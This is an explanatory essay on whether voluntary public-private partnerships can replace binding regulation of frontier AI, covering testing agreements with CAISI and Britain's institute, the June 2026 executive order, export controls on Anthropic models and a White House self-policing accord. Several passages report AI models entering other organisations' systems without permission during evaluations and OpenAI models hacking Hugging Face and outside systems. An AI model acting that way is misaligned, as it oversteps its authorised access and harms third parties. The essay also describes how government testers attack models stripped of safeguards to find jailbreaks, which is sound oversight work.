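# Public-private partnerships for AI oversight: can voluntary cooperation replace binding regulation?

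## How governments and AI developers came to share oversight

Public-private oversight of artificial intelligence is the sharing of safety work between governments and developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. A developer might promise to test its models for dangerous abilities, give government scientists early access to them, or let an outside auditor inspect its controls. At the federal level in the United States, almost all of this is voluntary, and no statute requires developers to take part. Some people think this cooperation can replace regulation, with better information and less delay. Others think companies will break their promises once keeping them means losing money or their lead over rivals, and that only law can bind them. Other proposals fall between these views and would write the law around existing partnerships.

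### What governments want to see, and why they need help

The models in question are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at any given time. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, calls the term "a moving relative benchmark". It says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are clearly in the lead, and that Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft in the United States and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China also build frontier models.

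A moving benchmark is hard to write into a rule, and each text has defined the models it covers differently. The pledges that seven companies made in July 2023, as quoted in Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, covered only models "more powerful than the current industry frontier". The archived text of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* instead compares a new model with the best one the same company has already produced. Both wordings excluded every model already on the market. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, uses a narrower category. A "covered frontier model" is one whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold, and a developer can learn only from the government whether its model qualifies.

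Governments want to examine AI models before release because some harm is hard to undo afterwards. If a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can copy them, so the company can't take them back. A model that stays on the company's own servers is easier to withdraw, but attackers still get its new abilities on launch day, at the same time as defenders. Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of how good its Mythos model was at cybersecurity work, and so at hacking, set off the process that led to the June order. Besides cyberattacks, the Center for American Progress, following the 2026 International AI Safety Report, lists help with chemical and biological weapons, models that slip out of human control, and broad social effects such as mass job loss. Testing a model before release is better suited to finding a dangerous ability than to predicting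 what millions of users will do to the labour market.

Such testing, known as pre-deployment evaluation, is difficult without the developer's help. An unreleased model sits on its developer's machines, and under the 2023 pledges, companies should keep the weights from any employee whose job does not require them. Running a large model through thousands of trials also takes a great deal of computing power. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That pays for little testing of the most advanced models. The people who trained a model also know best how to draw out what it can do, and an outsider who prompts it clumsily may conclude that it is harmless. Developers need the agencies too, because the agencies hold secret knowledge about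 weapons and cyberattacks that no company can collect for itself.

### Six arrangements, from the weakest in law to the strongest

What separates one arrangement from another is mostly who checks on the company and what happens if it breaks its word.

| Arrangement | What the developer does | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge, or voluntary commitment | Promises something that no law requires | The company itself, journalists, outside researchers | Bad publicity |
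| Testing agreement | Lets a government body test its models, often before release | The government's testers, as far as the agreed access allows | The government can complain or walk away |
| Code of practice | Follows detailed rules that a regulator accepts as one way of meeting a legal duty | The regulator | The company must show that it meets the duty by other means, or face the law's penalties |
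| External audit | Opens its controls to an outside body, which checks that they exist and work | The auditor, whom the company usually pays | A bad report, plus any penalty in the contract or law behind the audit |
| Reporting duty | Tells the government about tests or incidents because the law says so | The agency that receives the reports | Penalties for silence or false statements, though the model can still go on sale |
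| Preclearance | Waits for a government's approval before release | The approving agency | Release is illegal, and the agency can stop it |

The ranking is rough, and the external audit is the hardest to place. If a company hires an auditor because it promised to, the audit has no more legal force than the promise, but a statute could require the same audit and fine a company that refused it. A code of practice also gets its force from the law behind it. Signing the European Union's code for general-purpose models is optional, but the duties in the EU's AI Act apply whether or not a company signs. This is a form of co-regulation, in which the law sets the duty and companies or private bodies write or check much of the detail.

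Reporting duties and preclearance are binding regulation because the law requires them and backs them with penalties or the power to stop an activity. American states can also pass such rules, unless Congress overrides them (preemption).

Companies can also feel pressure to comply with requests that have no legal force. The June 2026 order explicitly states that it does not authorise preclearance. Ten days later the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the company had been planning an open launch. The Center for American Progress argues that these actions amount to licensing without a statute. It has a good case about the effect, since a request from officials did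 change a release. The think tank also infers that OpenAI complied for fear of being treated like Anthropic, which is plausible, but a company might also comply because it shares the government's concern or wants its goodwill.

### From the pledges of 2023 to the accord of 2026

The American arrangements began in May 2023, when President Biden and Vice President Harris met with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. On July 21, those four companies, together with Amazon, Meta and Inflection, announced voluntary commitments. In September, the White House added eight more signatories: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability.

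The text has eight points. Companies would have their own staff and outside experts "red-team" new models, meaning attack them to find weaknesses. Tests would cover biological, chemical and radiological risks, hacking, bias, and whether a model could copy itself. Companies would share what they learned about dangers with one another and governments, guard unreleased weights against thieves and insiders, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They would develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, and publish a report on the abilities and limits of each significant new model. Under the last two points, which are looser, companies would research risks to society and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

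These pledges did not tie test results to decisions. Ee and O'Brien, writing for the research group GovAI, noted that the pledges did not explain how red-teaming would affect whether to release a model, or how a company should decide whether to publish its weights. They also asked whether the pledges would help or hinder regulation. The White House called the pledges a bridge to government action, and the companies intended them to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". Congress has not yet passed a law that meets that condition.

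Biden added some compulsion on October 30, 2023, when he signed Executive Order 14110. The order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets presidents direct industry for national defence, to make developers of the most powerful models share information, including safety test results, with the Commerce Department. When the requirement was about to take effect, Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that companies did not yet have to follow a common standard for the tests. Officials could therefore learn what each company had found but could not compare results across companies. In the terms of the table, this was a reporting duty, and it lasted only until Trump repealed the order on returning to office in January 2025.

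Meanwhile, governments were building their own testing bodies. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute around the time of the summit it hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had yet to do so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The United States also founded an AI Safety Institute in 2023, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The institute had no power to regulate. In August 2024 it signed formal agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the EA Crux Project's wiki entry *US AI Safety Institute*.

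The most demanding pledges came from the next summit, in Seoul. On May 21, 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and this time the signatories were not only Western:

- from North America, Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI
- from Europe, Mistral AI
- from Asia and the Gulf, G42, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai

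The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records further signatories up to February 2025, and a text reproduced on Longterm Wiki puts the total at 20.

The full text, which the policy database AGORA reproduces in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), repeats the eight White House points almost word for word and calls them current best practice. It adds a safety framework, a document that each company would publish by the following summit, in France. The framework would set out the thresholds at which a severe risk from the company's models would become intolerable, how the company meant to stay below them, and what it would do if it reached one. If no safeguard could bring the risk back below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

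That goes well beyond the 2023 text because it connects a finding to a consequence. But the company sets the threshold and judges whether its model has crossed it. Governments give input on the thresholds "as appropriate". Signatories may change their approach if they publicly explain why. They may also withhold details that would increase risk or reveal too much commercial information, though they should still share those details with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

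In 2025 both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute, and in June the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American one into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) described CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, an announcement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, nevertheless welcomed the American change as a continuation of the institute's core mission.

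CAISI was renamed a second time in 2026. On September 29 Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). By October 12 Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) was using a matching new name for the centre, abbreviated CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes the centre's agreements with developers as voluntary. Its unclassified tests focus on cyber, biological and chemical dangers. According to the same page, the centre is also responsible for guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, so it both tests the companies' models and represents their interests abroad.

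In the months before the renaming, CAISI had made new testing agreements with developers, and the June order had invited companies to give the government access to covered frontier models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got them. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* points out that this order follows the same logic as the one Trump had repealed, which is that the government should see powerful models before the public does. Biden's order required companies to report, whereas participation under Trump's is voluntary. In August the administration went over the resulting framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the administration had no plans to publish it.

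On the same day as the order on terminology, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord under which the companies would set up internal controls, hire external auditors and have a board committee read the findings. Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Like the 2023 pledges, the accord leaves room for a later law: "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps". In early November, the administration had still not said how it would monitor compliance, ABC News reported.

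## How a government testing agreement works

CAISI can test a company's unreleased model only if the company agrees. The agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024 were memoranda of understanding, which have no legal force, as Jackson noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024). On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced three more agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to match the Commerce Secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic now "reflect updated MOUs".

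The government has not published these agreements. Outsiders know their terms only from press releases and the companies' accounts, which leave out how many days of access the testers get and whether a company may withhold a model.

### From first access to launch day

Suppose one of the five developers is a few weeks from releasing a new model. The developer first gives CAISI access to it. The 2024 memoranda covered each company's "major new models" before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

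The timing of testers' access varies. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving the testers access to its systems at several stages of development. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that CAISI used early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, to learn how the system was built, and attacked the product itself only after its release. An agreement to test before release therefore doesn't guarantee that the testers finish before release. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

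CAISI often receives a different version of a model from the one the public will get. The developer of a commercial chatbot trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, runs separate programs called classifiers that block suspicious questions and answers, and bans users who keep trying. A tester who gets a refusal learns about these protections but not about what the model could have answered without them. NIST says that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards for this reason. One such version is the "helpful-only" model, which answers requests that the commercial version would refuse.

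Testers need an unprotected model to measure how much help an attacker could get after defeating every safeguard or stealing the weights, and a protected model to measure how much work it takes to defeat the safeguards. Anthropic gave the American and British testers a range of versions, from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded, so that they could develop an attack on an exposed model and then refine it against stronger defences. The helpful-only model also gave them a standard for scoring how harmful an answer was. Anthropic also provided descriptions of how its safeguards were built, a record of known weaknesses, and live scores from its classifiers, so the testers could see how close each attempt came to getting through.

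Real attackers have none of this inside help. Few criminals may be able to find the weaknesses that testers find with it, so a long list of them does not by itself mean that a product is unsafe. Testers' failure to find weaknesses despite this help is better evidence about a product's safety.

In CAISI's unclassified work, a cyber test might ask the model to find flaws in software and write code that exploits them. A biological or chemical test checks whether the model's answers would get someone past the steps where an amateur usually fails. In each case, the testers want to know how much more a person could do with the model than with a search engine or an older model.

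Some of this testing has to happen in secret, because a good test question about a weapon can reveal part of how the weapon works, and the answer key reveals more. The 2026 agreements therefore allow testing in classified settings.

CAISI gets much of the expertise it needs from other agencies through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists experts from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. Ten national laboratories also joined, according to PNNL (2024), one of the ten. The taskforce covers more than CAISI's three unclassified subjects; MeriTalk also lists nuclear and radiological security, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Members may take part in evaluations,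 and they regularly send feedback through the taskforce.

An agreement with a measurement agency can therefore give the Pentagon and the NSA access to a developer's model. These agencies defend government networks, but they also have their own uses for a model that is good at hacking.

The testers then report to the developer. In 2024 the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest "potential safety improvements". The 2026 announcement refers to "voluntary product improvements" and adds a second purpose, which is to keep the government informed about AI capabilities and international competition. Testing a model can serve that purpose even if the developer changes nothing afterward. Anthropic reports daily communication with government testers during critical phases, and both Anthropic and OpenAI say they fixed weaknesses the testers found.

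The developer then decides whether to fix the model, delay it, restrict who may use it, or release it as planned. CAISI has no power to block the release, and none of the public terms require the developer to wait for the results.

### The second route, through the NSA

Executive Order 14409, issued on June 2, 2026, set up another route for models that are unusually good at hacking. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to design the system. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent department, plays a smaller part in this route. The three agencies had to consult it, through the head of NIST, along with several White House officials.

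The agencies' first task was to build a classified set of tests for cyber capabilities and to choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model is covered. The director consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the head of CISA and Pentagon officials "as appropriate", but does not need their agreement. NIST is not on that list. The government shares its assessments with developers as it sees fit, so a company could learn that its model is covered without learning why.

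Being covered places no duty on the developer. It opens a sequence of voluntary steps:

1. The developer asks the government whether a model under development is covered.
2. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners who will get early access.

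Under the order, the government can have a model for up to 30 days before the trusted partners get it. A developer that offered the government three days would still be within the terms. The order sets no limit on how long the partners can have the model before the public launch, so a developer that followed every step could launch much later than 30 days after handing over its model. Fortune (2026) described the 30 days as coming before "broader release", which sounds like the public launch but refers to the release to partners.

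The order does not define a trusted partner. Its stated purpose for early access is to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure. Elsewhere, it directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Early access is meant to let defenders repair their systems before attackers get the same model. This works only if the partners include organisations with important systems to protect and the staff to fix them quickly, and a rural hospital may have such systems but lack the staff.

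The order rules out preclearance and mandatory licences and permits only under Section 3, the part on frontier models. Officials cannot use that section as the legal basis for a licence, but this restriction does not prevent them from using other laws, because the order's general provisions preserve any authority an agency already has by statute.

The order imposes no penalty on a company that declines to take part. But *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, warns that such a company could be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting federal cybersecurity help or being chosen as a trusted partner. For a developer that sells to the government, losing contracts could cost more than a modest fine.

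The detailed framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), but people who attended White House briefings described parts of it to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the government will keep the models in high-security environments, limit which employees can use them and log everyone who does. Officials encouraged companies to hand over versions close to the finished product. Testing a near-final version makes the results more relevant to what the public will get, but leaves the company less time to fix serious problems.

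The reported framework also changes which models are covered. The order covers models based on their cyber capability. According to Axios, the framework instead covers closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. It could therefore cover a model that is dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking. It leaves out open models, which developers can't recall. The NSA's goal is broader than either definition. In August its deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

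### How the draft changed between May and June

Trump had planned to sign a nearly identical order on May 21 and had invited AI executives to the Oval Office. The White House called off the signing after what Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, describes as an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as something "doomers" wanted. Musk's company xAI had signed an agreement with CAISI two weeks earlier. Trump said publicly that he did not want a regulatory "blocker" in the way of America's lead over China.

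The clearest change in the final text was the cut in the government's access period from 90 days to 30. A source quoted in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) said that Sacks negotiated the shorter period, got the order limited to advanced models, and secured a voluntary framework while others were pushing for a mandatory one.

The ban on mandatory licensing may have been a smaller concession than it sounds, because Lennett reports that the May draft already contained it. Some officials had earlier compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that must approve new drugs before sale. Supporters of a mandatory system had failed to get it into the draft before the ceremony fell through, though they may have tried again afterwards. The companies certainly gained 60 days. A frontier model earns most while it is ahead of its rivals, and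 a three-month wait could have used up much of that lead.

### The British institute

The UK AI Security Institute has a similar job to CAISI. It says its safeguards work is meant to help governments understand AI's risks and help leading developers make their systems more secure. It also depends on the developers' consent. Levi and colleagues call British testing "currently voluntary", but judge the government's role in it to be more institutionalised than in the United States.

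Government testers have sometimes had very deep access. From May 2025, OpenAI gave the British testers unfinished versions of its safeguards, helpful-only models and its internal policy on biological misuse. The testers could also read the written reasoning of the models that monitor users for dangerous requests. OpenAI switched off some protections so the testers could attack others separately, and disabled the system that would have banned their accounts. OpenAI and the testers met about once a week through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, and OpenAI built special configurations in response to the testers' findings.

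OpenAI says this work was not tied to any one launch, and that continuing collaboration can achieve more than a single test before release. Anthropic agrees, with good reason, because testers who know a system well find subtler flaws. But companies also have another reason to prefer this arrangement, since testing with no fixed place before a launch never threatens the launch date.

A company can also withhold access when it chooses. The British institute helped test the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 before its release in 2026. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic then kept a later model, Mythos 5.1, from the institute's pre-release testing and limited access to selected American organisations. eWeek points out that a later review can still find problems, but too late for the company to change the safeguards before launch. Conner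 lists as an open question whether the American framework allows developers to share covered models with foreign governments.

### When a test goes badly

If government testers find that a model gives real help with a cyberattack and its developer wants to release it anyway, CAISI can tell the developer that releasing the model would be a mistake and warn other agencies through TRAINS. Under its agreement it can do little more, but other parts of the government have more leverage, and in June 2026 they used it in two ways.

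Before the voluntary framework existed, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy cited security concerns and asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time that the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI gave the model to around 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. A company that needs approval gives up some of the control over its choice of customers that it would keep if it only informed officials. On July 8 the administration gave what Axios called a "green light" for a broad launch,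 as the Center for American Progress recounts.

The government used a legal order to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commerce Department's export controls of June 12 applied only to foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees and U.S. residents. Anthropic shut both models off for every customer, presumably because it had no quick way to sort users by citizenship. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known American use of export controls of its kind.

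Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards, and argued that the method was narrow and exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. This is Anthropic's side of the dispute, and the government gave few reasons for its own, but it does show that cooperation had not protected the company. In the weeks before Fable's launch, Anthropic had worked with the US government, the British institute and others on thousands of hours of safeguard testing, and no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a very broad range of requests. Neither CAISI's agreements nor the June order offers a certificate that would stop another agency from acting later.

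The Commerce Department ended the directive on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert. Nextgov/FCW's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reported that Anthropic had agreed to further steps to limit misuse of Fable's cyber capabilities. When the model returned, it blocked some cybersecurity questions and passed them to a weaker model. The government got these stronger safeguards by using export controls, which no testing agreement had mentioned in public.

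The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) largely agrees with the Center for American Progress about these events, and traces them to the June order. But the order gave no one the power to remove Fable, and the Commerce Department would have had its export-control powers anyway.

| Body | What it can ask for | What it can compel | What it can do if a test goes badly |
|---|---|---|---|
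| CAISI | Access before and after release, versions without safeguards, technical documents | Nothing | Advise the developer and alert other agencies |
| NSA and its partner agencies under Order 14409 | Up to 30 days with a covered model, and a say in choosing trusted partners | Nothing, although the NSA director decides which models are covered | Ask the developer to fix the model or limit its release |
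| White House offices | A delayed or narrower launch, as with GPT-5.6 | Nothing under the order | Keep asking, or turn to an agency with legal powers |
| Commerce Department, using export controls | Stronger safeguards in return for lifting the controls | A halt to access by foreign nationals, which can take a model offline for everyone | Restrict the model, even after its release |
| UK AI Security Institute | Access before and after release, versions without safeguards, technical documents | Nothing | Advise the developer and inform the British government |

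## The case that voluntary cooperation is enough

Supporters of voluntary oversight believe that developers will test their models, admit problems and fix them without a new law, and that a law would hinder them. President Trump and David Sacks, his former AI adviser, hold this view most firmly. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, supports self-regulation with reservations, and the largest American developers have at least endorsed it publicly. When Trump issued his June 2026 order on frontier models, the White House wrote on social media that government oversight of the models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation" (Daily, Halse and colleagues, *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, 2026).

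### The White House accord

The fullest statement of the approach is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, xAI's Elon Musk and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Later White House statements name SpaceX, which owns xAI. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign, though Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI.

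The accord is also called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which is the title on the signed document, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Londoño (2026) also uses this name in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. Basu (2026) uses the accord's other name in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, and TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (2026) uses the Joint Commitment name, but both link to the same post on Trump's Truth Social account.

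Each company promises four layers of control and audit. The September text contained no dates, but the companies agreed to some on December 3.

| Layer | What the company promises | Date agreed in December | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cyber, biological and chemical threats, and to stop them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | A roadmap by December 31, 2026, and minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 | Which areas count as critical, and how good a control has to be |
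| Internal team | To check that the controls work and that the company fixes any faults | Form the team by December 31, 2026 | What the team can do if managers ignore it |
| External auditor or evaluator | To have an independent body assess whether the controls work | Hire one by December 31, 2026 | Who qualifies, when the audit must end, and whether the public sees the result |
| Board committee | To have independent directors read the reports and see that the company fixes the problems | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027 | What follows if the committee finds a breach |

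The structure resembles how large companies check their accounts, except that a financial auditor works to accounting standards the company did not write. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", so a weak control would pass if it worked as designed. According to TechSpot, companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and need not publish the findings. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out that the accord has no stated consequences for a company that ignores it.

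Some of these gaps can be defended. Six rival companies probably could not have agreed on auditing standards in time for a White House meeting, and publishing a full audit might reveal weaknesses to attackers. But a company could still publish a short summary of what its auditor found.

The signatories committed themselves to the four layers whether or not a later law requires them.

### What the companies have done since

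Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's task force for the follow-up. The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day window for its work. It also asked the president's council of science advisers to report on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

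The dates in the table come from the December 3 meeting between the task force and the six companies. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "committed" to minimum internal standards but only "will aim" to have their board committees meet. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) reports that the government and the companies had also not fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls must monitor.

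Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have a deadline for hiring auditors, but the auditors have none for finishing their work. An auditor who starts in December may also have to wait until the end of January for the minimum standards. Audits under the accord had presumably not begun by December, since the companies were still promising then to hire auditors.

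Even so, the follow-through is some evidence for voluntary cooperation. Nine weeks after signing a text with no dates, the companies accepted several without any law requiring it. Anyone can ask on January 1 whether each company has an auditor, though it will be much harder to find out whether the auditor is any good.

### Speed and expertise

One argument for leaving matters to the companies is that Congress cannot keep up. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said the legislative ideas in an earlier report by a House task force on AI had been "rendered obsolete" by advances in the technology. On this view, models gain new abilities within months, while a statute takes years to pass and is hard to amend, so a law that names particular tests or thresholds will soon make companies spend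 effort on outdated dangers. Companies can revise a voluntary standard as soon as they see it no longer fits, and the signatories of the accord agreed to meet regularly for this purpose.

The government's reported definition of the models to be tested changed between the June order and the August framework, which gives the argument some support. If Congress had written the June definition into a statute, officials would have needed a new law to change it.

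But the argument applies mainly to detailed rules. The accord's four layers specify no test, threshold or model size, so they are unlikely to go out of date quickly. Congress could copy them into a statute almost word for word, and the statute would stay current as long as the accord would. Johnson also blamed "elusive" consensus, which is a separate obstacle because a divided Congress would struggle to pass a law even if the technology stopped changing.

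Trump's own argument is about expertise. Duball reports that he told reporters after the signing that frontier models are very complex and that outsiders struggle to "get into" them. The premise is strong, given how much CAISI relies on developers' help. Supporters reason that if officials need developers to explain a model, the developers may as well run the checks.

That shows who should do much of the technical work, but not who should decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. That decision is partly a judgement about how much danger the public should bear. The accord also relies on outside auditors. If outsiders can understand a model well enough to audit it under a private contract, they can also audit it under a law.

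### Candour

Supporters of voluntary cooperation argue that companies would tell a government partner more about dangerous flaws in their models if it had no power to penalize them. If reporting a flaw could lead to a fine, a company's lawyers will want to read every report before it goes out, and may prefer that staff not write some of them at all. Without that threat, engineers can take a problem to government testers while they still only half understand it.

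The testing agreements are some evidence for this, because Anthropic and OpenAI gave government testers deep access that no law required. Companies have also made embarrassing facts public. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission during evaluations, and Meta and OpenAI have disclosed testing incidents too, according to Mascellino. But California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act was already in force by then, so it is hard to tell how much of this openness was voluntary.

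The argument also assumes that officials will not punish a company for what they learn. The June export controls on Anthropic's models, which followed weeks of joint safeguard testing, cast doubt on that. Developers may disclose less as a result, whether or not Congress passes a law. A law could make disclosure safer by penalising concealment and sparing companies that promptly report their own mistakes. Fear of penalties is therefore a good reason to be careful about what the law punishes, but a weak reason to have no duty to report.

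### China and smaller rivals

Trump's worry about a regulatory "blocker" concerns preclearance. A company waiting for approval loses part of its lead, while its Chinese competitors don't need Washington's approval. How long reviews would take, and how much that would help China, are empirical questions. The argument is much weaker against requirements to report incidents or hire an auditor, because a company can do either without delaying a launch.

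The argument is even weaker if the United States and China can agree on rules. Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety when he announced the accord, according to *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (The Star, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is more hopeful. He told Vanity Fair that Washington and Beijing could adopt common safety standards and verify each other's compliance, as *Sam Altman says the Trump AI accord is a start* (Stan, 2026) reports.

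Supporters also fear that licensing would protect the leading companies from competition. A developer with billions in revenue can afford a compliance department, whereas a start-up might have to hire lawyers before it has a product. The longer approval takes, the greater the start-up's disadvantage, because it has less money to live on while it waits.

The voluntary system has a similar problem. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that smaller developers were unhappy that the administration kept its August testing framework private. A published statute would at least let a small company read the rules. Under the accord, the six signatories will also write safety standards together, and nothing in the text gives smaller developers a role in writing them.

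Competition law limits how far the six can cooperate. Altman said that AI companies would need antitrust exemptions before they could discuss slowing down together. The government would therefore have to act before developers could promise a joint slowdown, the safety commitment that would require the largest sacrifice from them.

### Customers, insurers and courts

Huang defended self-policing by arguing that "Safety is how trust is earned." A bank or hospital will not want an AI agent that breaks into other people's computers, so a developer with a bad record should lose business. Insurers can also charge a careless company more or refuse to cover it, and courts can make it pay for damage under existing laws. Rivals may add some pressure too. Altman conceded that in some sense the accord "has no real power", but expected it to put social pressure on the companies, which will have to deal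 with one another for years.

OpenAI's recent conduct gives this argument some support. Altman said the company had paused a training run because it needed more progress on alignment and on monitoring its models. It also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra.

AI companies also face legal risk. Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its planned share sale. OpenAI faces a class action over its models' hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Duball reports that the plaintiffs rely partly on a California computer-fraud law and argue that OpenAI is not excused because the model acted autonomously.

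Still, customers can punish a company only for what they know about. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Its reporters had seen company emails that customers had not. Because the accord does not require anyone to publish an audit, it gives the market little new information to act on.

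Courts have other limits. Anthropic's prospectus cited uncertainty about which laws apply to harm from its chatbots, and a developer that cannot predict its liability may not know how much to spend on avoiding it. Courts also award damages after the harm has happened, and no company can pay more than it is worth. Liability is therefore better suited to harms such as a stolen database than to a catastrophe. Insurance has the same weakness because insurers cap what they cover.

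Trump also relies on criminal law. He said that frontier models would be used for good, and that "when they're not, I believe we are going to nab them", naming the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. Prosecutors can charge someone who uses a model to attack a hospital, but it is less clear whom they would charge when a model breaks into a system that nobody told it to enter.

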